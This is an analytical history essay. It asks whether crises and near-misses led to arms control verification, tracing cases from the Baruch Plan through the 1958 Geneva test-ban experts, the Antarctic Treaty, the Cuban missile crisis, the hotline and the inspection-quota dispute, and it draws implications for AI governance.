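# Whether crises and near-misses came before arms control verification, and what the record implies for AI

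## What verification is, and how to tell whether a crisis produced it

Arms control verification is how one party to an arms control agreement checks whether another is keeping it. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's standard 1961 definition of arms control covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Arms control agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some gave foreign inspectors access to missile bases, while others required little more than regular reports.

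People who want governments to coordinate on AI often appeal to the history of arms control. Many of them think governments won't seriously coordinate until something goes badly wrong, and they usually cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Testing that belief requires first deciding what counts as verification and what evidence would show that a crisis produced it.

### Why rivals who want a limit still have to check it

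Two rival states can both gain from limiting a weapon and still be unable to rely on each other's word. Either may gain more by building in secret while the other holds back, and the state that kept its promise may then be worse off than if it had never signed.

Some arms limits do not need inspectors, and Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require no formal inspections. They think the fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind does more to make states comply than a treaty's legal status does. They also think arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. When a weapon might decide a war, governments usually want a way to check that the other side is complying.

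A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying. Inspectors collect the information and report what they find, and governments decide whether it amounts to a breach. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) noted that states had never agreed on a definition of verification for nuclear disarmament, and wrote a working one for its own use.

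According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. This standard doesn't require detecting every violation, since a few hidden warheads make little difference under a treaty that permits a hundred. They would matter a great deal if the treaty permitted none.

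Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of the problem. One state may arm in secret. The other watches, and may respond with a build-up of its own or an attack. If the watcher has only its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal. G is what the cheat gains by ending up armed, compared with ending up caught and punished. The cost of arming is k, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the loss a cheat can expect if the secret comes out, and the right side is the gain from trying. Better watching raises τ, so a deal can hold even when the gain from trying is larger.

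Letting inspectors go anywhere at any time would raise τ to 1. In the model, some deal is then always possible, however tempting the cheating, provided the inspectors learn only whether the state is complying. In practice they learn more. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn what an attacker would need to know about the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness for the watcher to be sure of compliance, but not so much that the watcher would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the minimum openness needed is above the maximum that is safe, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

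Between the world wars, the naval treaties of Washington and London limited large warships without any inspection, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain did not want them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, would find out. These remarks come from internal cabinet papers, which makes them better evidence than anything a delegate said in public.

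The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and what surrounds it. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are few, large and slow. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that many military bases could do, and it looks much like conventional explosives testing, so verifying a ban on it would require far more intrusive inspections. Commercial secrets also matter. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the biological weapons ban because it might expose proprietary information. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) extends the reasoning to AI, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a narrower limit on developing superintelligence has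 better prospects.

### Four kinds of arrangement

Agreements differ greatly in how much they let one side see of the other. A communication link, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, is a dedicated channel between governments for emergencies. Each side learns only what the other chooses to send. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication link for AI incidents.

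A confidence-building measure makes a state's activity more transparent, usually without giving anyone a right to check. States give notice of military exercises, list their arms transfers in a UN register, or submit declarations under the biological weapons ban. A false declaration can look the same on paper as a true one. Officials also use the term more broadly. *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes both communication and verification measures. A statement that a crisis "led to confidence-building measures" could therefore refer to a telephone line or a team of inspectors.

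National technical means are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors with which a state monitors others without entering their territory. SIPRI's *Verification* traces the phrase to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A state runs these sensors alone, but a treaty can make monitoring easier. In the US–Soviet missile agreement of the same year, reproduced in Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2022), each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against the other's sensors. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, argue that satellites now make it almost impossible to hide the building of a large missile silo field, and that analysts can count submarines in port and bombers on airfields. Warheads are harder to monitor. Even if a state opened its missiles to a passing satellite, nobody could tell from the pictures whether the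 cones on top were nuclear or decoys.

On-site inspection is a right for foreign or international inspectors to enter a place and look. The best-known version is safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's own accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. This works at declared sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would rather use an undeclared one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, while the strongest later systems had no known major failure. However, a perfectly hidden violation would leave no trace in the record.

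Some treaties therefore add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. A right to inspect can go unused for decades. The UN panel of 2007 observed that states make challenge inspections routinely under some agreements and hardly ever under others.

A crisis can lead to an agreement without leading to verification, but evidence for the first is often offered as evidence for the second. The Cuban missile crisis came before a hotline, which verified nothing, and a partial nuclear test ban, both in 1963. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parties checked the test ban only by national technical means, with no inspectors on the ground, after failing to agree on the number of inspections that a complete ban would need.

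### Four kinds of shock

People also use "crisis" for events that have little in common. Strictly, a crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a serious chance of war and have little time to decide. A near-miss is an accident, false alarm or misreading that could have caused a catastrophe but did not. A damaging incident, such as a chemical attack or a reactor accident, causes real harm. An exposed violation is the discovery that a state has broken an arms control commitment or hidden a weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues give the example of Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group revealed in 2002. These categories can overlap. A gas attack by a state that has signed the chemical weapons ban is both a damaging incident and an exposed violation.

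The differences matter because the shocks reach different people. Leaders live through a crisis. A near-miss can influence only those who hear about it, and governments have kept some secret for years. A damaging incident is more likely to reach the public quickly. An exposed violation may interest mainly specialists, but it shows them where the existing checks failed. According to Baker, policymakers greatly strengthened the inspection system because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons in spite of it. But a state can break a commitment only after making one, so exposed violations are more useful for explaining why checking became stricter than why it began.

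### Three possible answers

The simplest answer is that governments let foreigners inspect their secrets only after a shock, such as a scare or a disaster. One clear case of rivals agreeing to inspectors without a shock would refute this claim, but a long list of treaties that followed crises would not prove it.

Others hold that steady negotiation and technical work suffice. Their favourite example is the group of scientific experts who worked for two decades on how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the group's research as unconnected to political negotiations, and credits it with a shared understanding of the options for verification. The treaty that drew on this work has a worldwide network of sensors, but it has never entered into force, so its right to on-site inspection has not taken effect. Baker adds that all the strongest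 nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones, but this fits patient work and a series of shocks, each followed by an upgrade, equally well.

A third view, between these two, is that a shock speeds up what people have already prepared. If this is right, agreement should come quickly after a shock when a draft and a workable method already exist, and shocks should produce little when they don't. This view is also the easiest to fit to any case in hindsight, because almost every treaty had some earlier draft. Supporting it therefore requires evidence that a shock changed a treaty's date or terms.

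### Why "after" does not show "because of"

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Arland and Borland, have argued for six years over a treaty on medium-range missiles. In March a faulty radar in Arland signals an attack, and for eleven minutes Arland's generals prepare to retaliate. In September the two governments sign a treaty that provides for inspectors, and the newspapers credit the false alarm for the agreement.

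Then the archives open and show that a draft from two years earlier already contained every article but one, on whether inspectors could enter a factory that also made permitted missiles. Engineers had solved that problem in February with a scanner that reveals only a missile's length. In January, Borland had elected a new president who wanted to spend the missile money on pensions. Without the false alarm, the treaty might still have come in September, or in July if recriminations over the alarm delayed the negotiations by two months.

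If the archived meeting records had instead shown that Arland's generals blocked the scanner until March, then dropped their objection in April and gave the eleven minutes as their reason, we could reasonably credit the alarm with the treaty's date, though not its contents.

Frequent alarms are misleading too. If that border has a false alarm every year, any treaty the two countries sign will come no more than a year after one, whatever their reason for signing. It is also easy to forget the alarms that no treaty followed.

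Five questions help to separate these possibilities in a real case.

- Was the proposal on the table before the shock? If it was, the shock did not supply the idea, though it may still have won over the people who were blocking it.
- What did each side concede afterwards? A shock that mattered ought to show up as a changed position, such as a government accepting visits it had refused a month earlier.
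- Do participants or documents credit the shock? Minutes from the time are worth more than memoirs, whose writers know how the story ended. *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns that few documents are available from the Soviet side, and that policymakers have often pursued several aims through one agreement, so a single quotation rarely settles the matter.
- What else changed at the time? Coe and Vaynman explain the 1972 missile agreement by better satellites and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by redesigned inspections, and neither explanation depends on a crisis. Vaynman looks to political upheaval inside the rival state.
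- How much checking did the parties agree to? It can be anything from a telephone line to inspectors with a right to visit places the host never declared. A crisis that produced only the telephone line is no evidence that crises produce inspectors.

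## 1945 to 1962: inspection plans, fallout and the first treaty with inspectors

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombings of August 1945 were the largest shock in the history of arms control, and no agreement on the bomb followed. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* puts the death toll by the end of that year at 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. Ten months after the bombings, the United States offered to give up the weapon under a system of control more intrusive than any that governments have accepted since, but the effort had collapsed by 1948.

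American officials began thinking about inspection before the atomic bombings of Japan. In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, warned President Truman that control would need "thoroughgoing rights of inspection" of a kind nobody had yet contemplated. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection would not work if each nation kept running its own nuclear industry. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added punishments for violators to the committee's plan and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

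Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb material, and license the rest. This would have made inspection much easier, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and finding anyone else running one would be enough to prove a violation. No great power could veto a punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system was working.

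Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months before designing the controls. The Soviet position then shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers in which his foreign minister, Molotov, asked in November 1946 to add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, because the Americans were attacking it for not addressing control. Stalin approved. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a plan for reporting and inspection that Fischer compares to the rules most states accepted twenty years later. The United States and its allies rejected the plan as inadequate.

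Fischer relays a report that the news of Hiroshima left Stalin greatly shaken, and on 20 August 1945 Stalin put the head of his secret police in charge of building a Soviet bomb. The bombing had made Moscow want the weapon, although it led Washington to offer international control. The UN commission voted on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The first Soviet reactor had started up four days earlier, according to *When the IAEA was born* (Goldschmidt, 2006). Under the plan, inspectors would have found the Soviet Union racing to build its first bomb, while the United States kept its own bombs until the final stage. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. The recollection is late, but the date on which the Soviet programme began supports it.

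### Open Skies and the founding of the IAEA

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He wanted to make a surprise attack impossible. The Soviet premier, Bulganin, promised to study this "Open Skies" offer, but Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, refused it at the buffet the same evening. The US State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". He said the flights would merely confirm what each side's intelligence services already knew in fragments. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov how valuable good photographs of enemy positions would have been to him during the war, and Zhukov agreed.

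The Soviet Union's own inspection plan, dated 10 May 1955, would have placed inspectors at ports and airports. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told his advisers that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev accepted his, and that Khrushchev had walked off without replying. He had also told Khrushchev that the Soviet plan needed too many inspectors to be practical. Each government had proposed some inspection of the other's territory without a crisis prompting it, but neither accepted the other's plan.

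At about the same time, the Soviet Union agreed to join talks on an international atomic agency, though the larger issues at Geneva almost completely overshadowed the news. Eisenhower had proposed the agency in December 1953. Nuclear states would hand over some of their material, and the agency would distribute it for peaceful use and check that nobody turned it into weapons. Fear was part of the reason for the proposal, because the Soviet Union had tested what Americans took to be a hydrogen bomb that August. Fischer also points to American companies' worries about losing reactor sales to Britain and Canada, and to the failure of secrecy to keep other countries from learning the technology. He thinks Soviet agreement would have been inconceivable in the last years of Stalin, who died in March 1953.

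Eighty-one countries met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to settle the agency's statute, and they nearly failed because they disagreed about inspection. India complained that inspectors would visit countries that needed help with nuclear power but not the countries with bombs, which would not need any. Its delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected most strongly to letting the agency decide what happened to the plutonium that a country's reactors produced. Goldschmidt, who led the French delegation, and a Swiss colleague drafted a compromise that let countries keep the plutonium they needed for research and for their reactors. The Americans accepted it after thinking about it for 48 hours. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the success of the negotiations was the most significant thing about them.

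On paper the inspectors had sweeping powers, including access at all times to places, data and people, but only for projects that the agency helped with and arrangements that states chose to put under its checks. Joining the agency did not oblige a state to admit inspectors. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that in 1957 the IAEA "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor, and most of its work came with later treaties. The superpowers had not needed a crisis to create an inspectorate, but they had created it mainly to inspect other countries.

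### Castle Bravo and the demand to stop testing

The campaign for a test ban, by contrast, grew out of a damaging incident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout drifted over the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American forces took two days or more to evacuate the Marshall Islanders living there. Many people on Rongelap suffered radiation burns. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died and several others fell seriously ill (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

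India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called that year for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Twenty-nine Asian and African states meeting at Bandung in April 1955 demanded a test ban, and British protesters marched to Aldermaston in 1958. The Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) argues that pressure from states without nuclear weapons and from protest movements drove the superpowers towards a test ban they did not much want. The Soviet Union first proposed a separate test ban in 1955, and a treaty followed eight years later, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*.

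Bravo thus helped to put a test ban on the agenda, but it did not settle how to check one, and indirectly it made checking harder. Gerald Johnson, who ran tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled that worries about fallout spurred the development of underground testing, after shots had been delayed by up to three weeks until the wind was safe. On 19 September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its radioactivity. Aircraft can collect debris from an atmospheric test far from the site, but a sealed underground test produces only ground shaking, which can be mistaken for an earthquake.

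### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six of their allies met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and debris, but had much more trouble with underground explosions.

Their method relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and the first to reach a distant station. A buried explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push at some stations, which moves the ground up, and a pull at others, which moves it down. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion. Upward first movements at every station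 do not prove that there was an explosion, because an earthquake may have moved the ground down only in places without stations. The first movement from a small event is also faint enough to be lost in the ordinary trembling of the ground. The experts wanted a clear reading from at least five stations.

This requirement determined the size of the network. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 and suggested using existing earthquake stations as well. Western delegates objected that a country could cheat by switching a few wires at its own station to make a push look like a pull. Sir William Penney of Britain offered the compromise that the conference adopted, which was to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. It called for 160 to 170 control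 posts on land, with 100 to 110 on continents and the rest on islands, and about ten ships. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180, which matches the posts and ships together.

Even this network would have left between 20 and 100 events a year that might be either earthquakes or five-kiloton tests, and inspectors would have had to visit the site of each one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for fresh tunnels and signs of heavy work, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Below five kilotons, the posts would have detected many explosions but identified few of them.

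In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA official Scoville counted three political concessions by the Soviet side: sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts inside the Soviet Union with at least 30 staff each, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. He concluded that Moscow had no plan to cheat at the time, and he had little reason to invent that view for readers inside American intelligence. But the experts left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

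The science was also weaker than it looked, since Rainier was the only underground nuclear test available to study. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, based on new tests in Nevada, the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that the Soviet Union and China might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that could not be told apart from explosions. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that firing a bomb in a huge cavern could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An official panel put the reduction closer to tenfold, and the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* recommended more seismometers at each post and a grid of unmanned stations between them. The Soviet delegates were outraged that the United States was looking for ways to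 break a treaty it wanted.

Much of the American pessimism turned out to be mistaken. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists put the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that looked like five-kiloton tests at roughly zero a year. The error lay partly in how the Americans converted ground movement into explosive power. They appear to have used

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for the same magnitude in Nevada, and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carried the signal better. It took years of research to find this out, and much of that research began because the Geneva talks had exposed how little anyone knew.

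### The moratorium, the U-2 and the lost summit

Formal treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958, and by early November the three nuclear powers had all stopped testing. The pause lasted almost three years, with no inspectors or control posts, and in that time the negotiators came closer to agreement than ever before. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban every test except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and a joint research programme, provided that everyone also refrained from smaller tests for the time being, but it did not accept the number of inspections.

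On 1 May 1960, about two weeks before the leaders were due to meet in Paris, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory and captured the pilot. U-2s had been photographing the country without permission since 1956, giving Eisenhower part of the aerial access that Khrushchev had refused him in 1955. The summit collapsed. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Eisenhower called his failure to conclude a test ban the deepest disappointment of his presidency.

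The U-2 affair removed an opportunity to negotiate, though it is hard to say that it prevented a treaty. The Geneva talks continued. On 12 May the Americans proposed 21 control posts in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet side answered with 15. It also wanted no inspections while the first posts were being built, which would probably take four years. A friendly summit might have bridged these gaps, but they were wide and remained when Americans elected John F. Kennedy that November.

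The next confrontation, the Berlin crisis, did not help either. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began its largest series of nuclear tests so far. It cited Berlin and France's recent tests as reasons, but Richards and Zavales call these pretexts, because the series had obviously been in preparation for some time. One bomb, on 30 October, had an estimated yield of 58 megatons. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks and in the atmosphere the following April. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962.

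By the summer of 1962, fallout from nuclear testing had raised radioactivity around the world, and scientists were warning about radioactive iodine in milk. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties in a new forum of eighteen nations. One would have banned all tests, with inspections, while the other left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected both, but the treaty of August 1963 was almost identical to the second draft, which had been proposed seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis began.

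### Antarctica

On 1 December 1959, during the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other states signed the Antarctic Treaty, which allows the kind of inspection that the two rivals could not agree on at Geneva. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Article VII, in the United Nations' published text, lets each original party name its own citizens as observers, with "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". Observers may enter any station and inspect from the air. They need no suspicious event to justify a visit, and nobody can veto one.

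No crisis between the superpowers led to the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. The nearest thing to a shock was a scuffle in 1952, when Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The main obstacle was territory. Seven countries have claims, some of them overlapping, which other countries do not recognise; the United States and Russia maintain a basis for claims of their own (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Article IV protects all these positions without settling them, so no country had to give up its position to sign.

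Another reason inspection was easy to accept was that neither superpower kept weapons in Antarctica, so an observer could learn nothing there that would help an attacker. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arose. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign aircraft fly over all of Antarctica, four years after Khrushchev had refused to let them fly over Soviet bases.

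The treaty therefore refutes the simplest claim, that rivals accept inspectors only after a shock. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they open valuable military sites only after one. The best evidence against that claim from these years is that Soviet scientists at Geneva in 1958 accepted, in principle, control posts and inspections on Soviet soil. No confrontation had forced them to, although Bravo and the protests had helped bring about the talks. But they did so in a report by experts, whose governments never turned it into a treaty.

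## 1962 to 1963: the Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. It ended on 28 October, when Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. People who believe that arms control requires a scare base that belief mostly on this sequence of events.

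During the crisis Kennedy told his brother that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even, according to the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison, 2022) treats the hotline and the arms control treaties of the following decades as lessons that leaders drew from those two weeks. But both governments had been discussing a hotline and a test ban before the crisis, so judging its effect depends on what changed afterwards.

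### Slow messages and stray aircraft

In October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had to pass through embassies, code clerks and translators. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a letter of about 3,000 words offering to end the crisis if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The Americans took more than 12 hours to receive and translate it, according to Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*. Before Kennedy had replied, a second letter arrived, which also demanded that the United States take its missiles out of Turkey. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy's advisers basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted.

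*Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) explains that Khrushchev turned to public radio because the diplomatic channels were too slow. When Radio Moscow announced the withdrawal on 28 October, Kennedy said in his reply that he was answering before the official text had reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Because anyone could listen to the radio, Robert Kennedy had to deliver the secret part of the deal, on the missiles in Turkey, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

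Some of the most dangerous events were outside the leaders' control. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without orders from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. The same day another U-2 lost its way over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Buchleiter points out in *Crises as Catalysts* that American intelligence had also failed to notice that more than a hundred tactical nuclear missiles were already in Cuba. A direct line might have helped Kennedy explain the stray aircraft, but it could not have stopped a local commander from firing.

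### Inspectors for Cuba

The crisis produced a demand for inspectors. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), Kennedy asked the Soviet Union to stop work on the bases and make the weapons there unusable, "under effective United Nations arrangements". Khrushchev agreed to let UN representatives confirm that his troops had dismantled the sites. Fidel Castro, whom he had not consulted, refused to let the inspectors into Cuba, so the United States checked the withdrawal from the air and photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships.

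Khrushchev's consent was a small concession, even though he had resisted foreign inspectors for years. The inspectors would have gone to Cuba rather than the Soviet Union, to look at sites that American aircraft had already photographed, and the missiles were leaving anyway.

The two governments never formalized the settlement either. The State Department's *Telegram 2541 from USUN, December 31* records that their negotiators were still arguing over its wording at the end of the year, because the Soviet side held that Kennedy's public statements went beyond the leaders' letters. A later American memorandum, published by the State Department, called the understanding "an implicit one, which was never formally buttoned down".

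### The hotline before and after October

The idea of a direct line between the leaders was at least four years old by then. According to Miller, the first unsuccessful attempt to raise it was in 1958. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter urging Eisenhower and Khrushchev to set up a telephone line with interpreters on call day and night. Thousands of readers wrote in support. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) reports that Gorkin also appealed in person to Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev, and that all three publicly backed the idea.

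Thomas Schelling, then working for the Defense Department, persuaded State Department planners to support a similar proposal in 1961. But some others at the State Department objected to the president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, warned of Russian tricks.

Intelligence analysts had doubts too. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) accepted that a line would help if a single missile or bomber escaped control. Moscow would probably believe a warning, since nobody would begin a war by firing one weapon and then announcing it. But in a real confrontation each side might want to keep the other guessing, and a leader with a telephone could demand explanations that the other did not wish to give. The analysts also expected Khrushchev to call whenever an American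 reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet borders.

Both governments nevertheless included proposals for better communications in their disarmament plans before the crisis, the United States on 18 April 1962 and the Soviet Union on 16 July. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union offered its proposal only as part of a plan for general and complete disarmament.

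On 12 December 1962, six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed the hotline as a standalone agreement. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. Miller reports that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. His source is the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. Willrich was well placed to know what his colleagues thought but had no access to Soviet deliberations. The negotiators signed a memorandum on 20 June, after nineteen sessions.

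The crisis therefore explains much of the hotline's timing. The proposal and the technology already existed, and both governments had accepted the principle. After the crisis, they stopped tying the hotline to the rest of disarmament. Allison's account, in which Kennedy proposed the link immediately after the crisis and Khrushchev accepted, leaves out the earlier proposals and the months of waiting. Moscow might have accepted a separate offer in the summer of 1962, but the crisis gave both sides a good reason to stop waiting for a larger deal.

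The hotline was a pair of teletype terminals, not the red telephone shown in films. A cable joined them, running 4,800 miles through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier was used to coordinate operations. Operators in Washington typed in English and those in Moscow in Russian. The machines encoded each message and decoded it at the other end, where translators translated it. At 66 words a minute, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October would have arrived in about 45 minutes, plus the time to translate it. Written messages avoided the risk of an interpreter's mistake during a tense conversation. The cable was easy to damage. Thacher collected press reports that a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer had each cut it by accident.

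The hotline did not let either government check what the other said. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and President Johnson ordered American warships towards the Syrian coast. When Johnson sent assurances over the hotline that Israel was ending its attacks in Syria, Kosygin answered that the information "is not borne out".

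Simon and Simon think the hotline's main value was symbolic. By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were at least as fast, yet leaders kept using the hotline. They argue that choosing it was a way of asking the other side to suspend its distrust for a while. They tested this on two wars, in 1967 and 1973, that the superpowers managed without fighting each other. Both cases ended well, so this test cannot show how often such a request fails.

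### Three inspections or seven

Agreeing on inspectors for a complete test ban was much harder. Before the crisis the West had wanted about 20 visits a year to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and Moscow had offered three. Time's *Russia* quotes Khrushchev as complaining, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew even that offer and insisted that each country's own instruments were enough.

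Khrushchev reopened the question after the crisis. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba out of the way, they could "solve a far simpler question", the end of nuclear tests. He would accept two or three inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. The letter is good evidence that the crisis affected his position, because he wrote it at the time and made the connection himself. But the Soviet Union had made the same offer from 1959 to 1961, as the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* pointed out in March 1963.

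The idea of unmanned stations was newer, but it also predated the crisis. Soviet and American scientists had discussed these "black boxes" in September 1962 at Pugwash, a series of private conferences for scientists from both blocs. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), dated 28 December, Kennedy objected that Khrushchev's three proposed sites lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes. Instruments there would detect more events but do little to identify the suspicious ones. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the sites.

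The two sides also disagreed about what the United States had already offered. Khrushchev believed Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy answered that the only range Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In February 1963 Kuznetsov told the Geneva conference that Dean had accepted three, and Dean wrote a long denial, reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963).

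By Dean's account, he and Kuznetsov met in New York the day after the American elections of November 1962. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections, so Dean explained what he had meant. The Americans wanted one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had put these events at no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. Recent research on detection allowed a lower figure, closer to eight or ten. Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed two or three. When Dean rejected it, Kuznetsov said, "then there can be no agreement".

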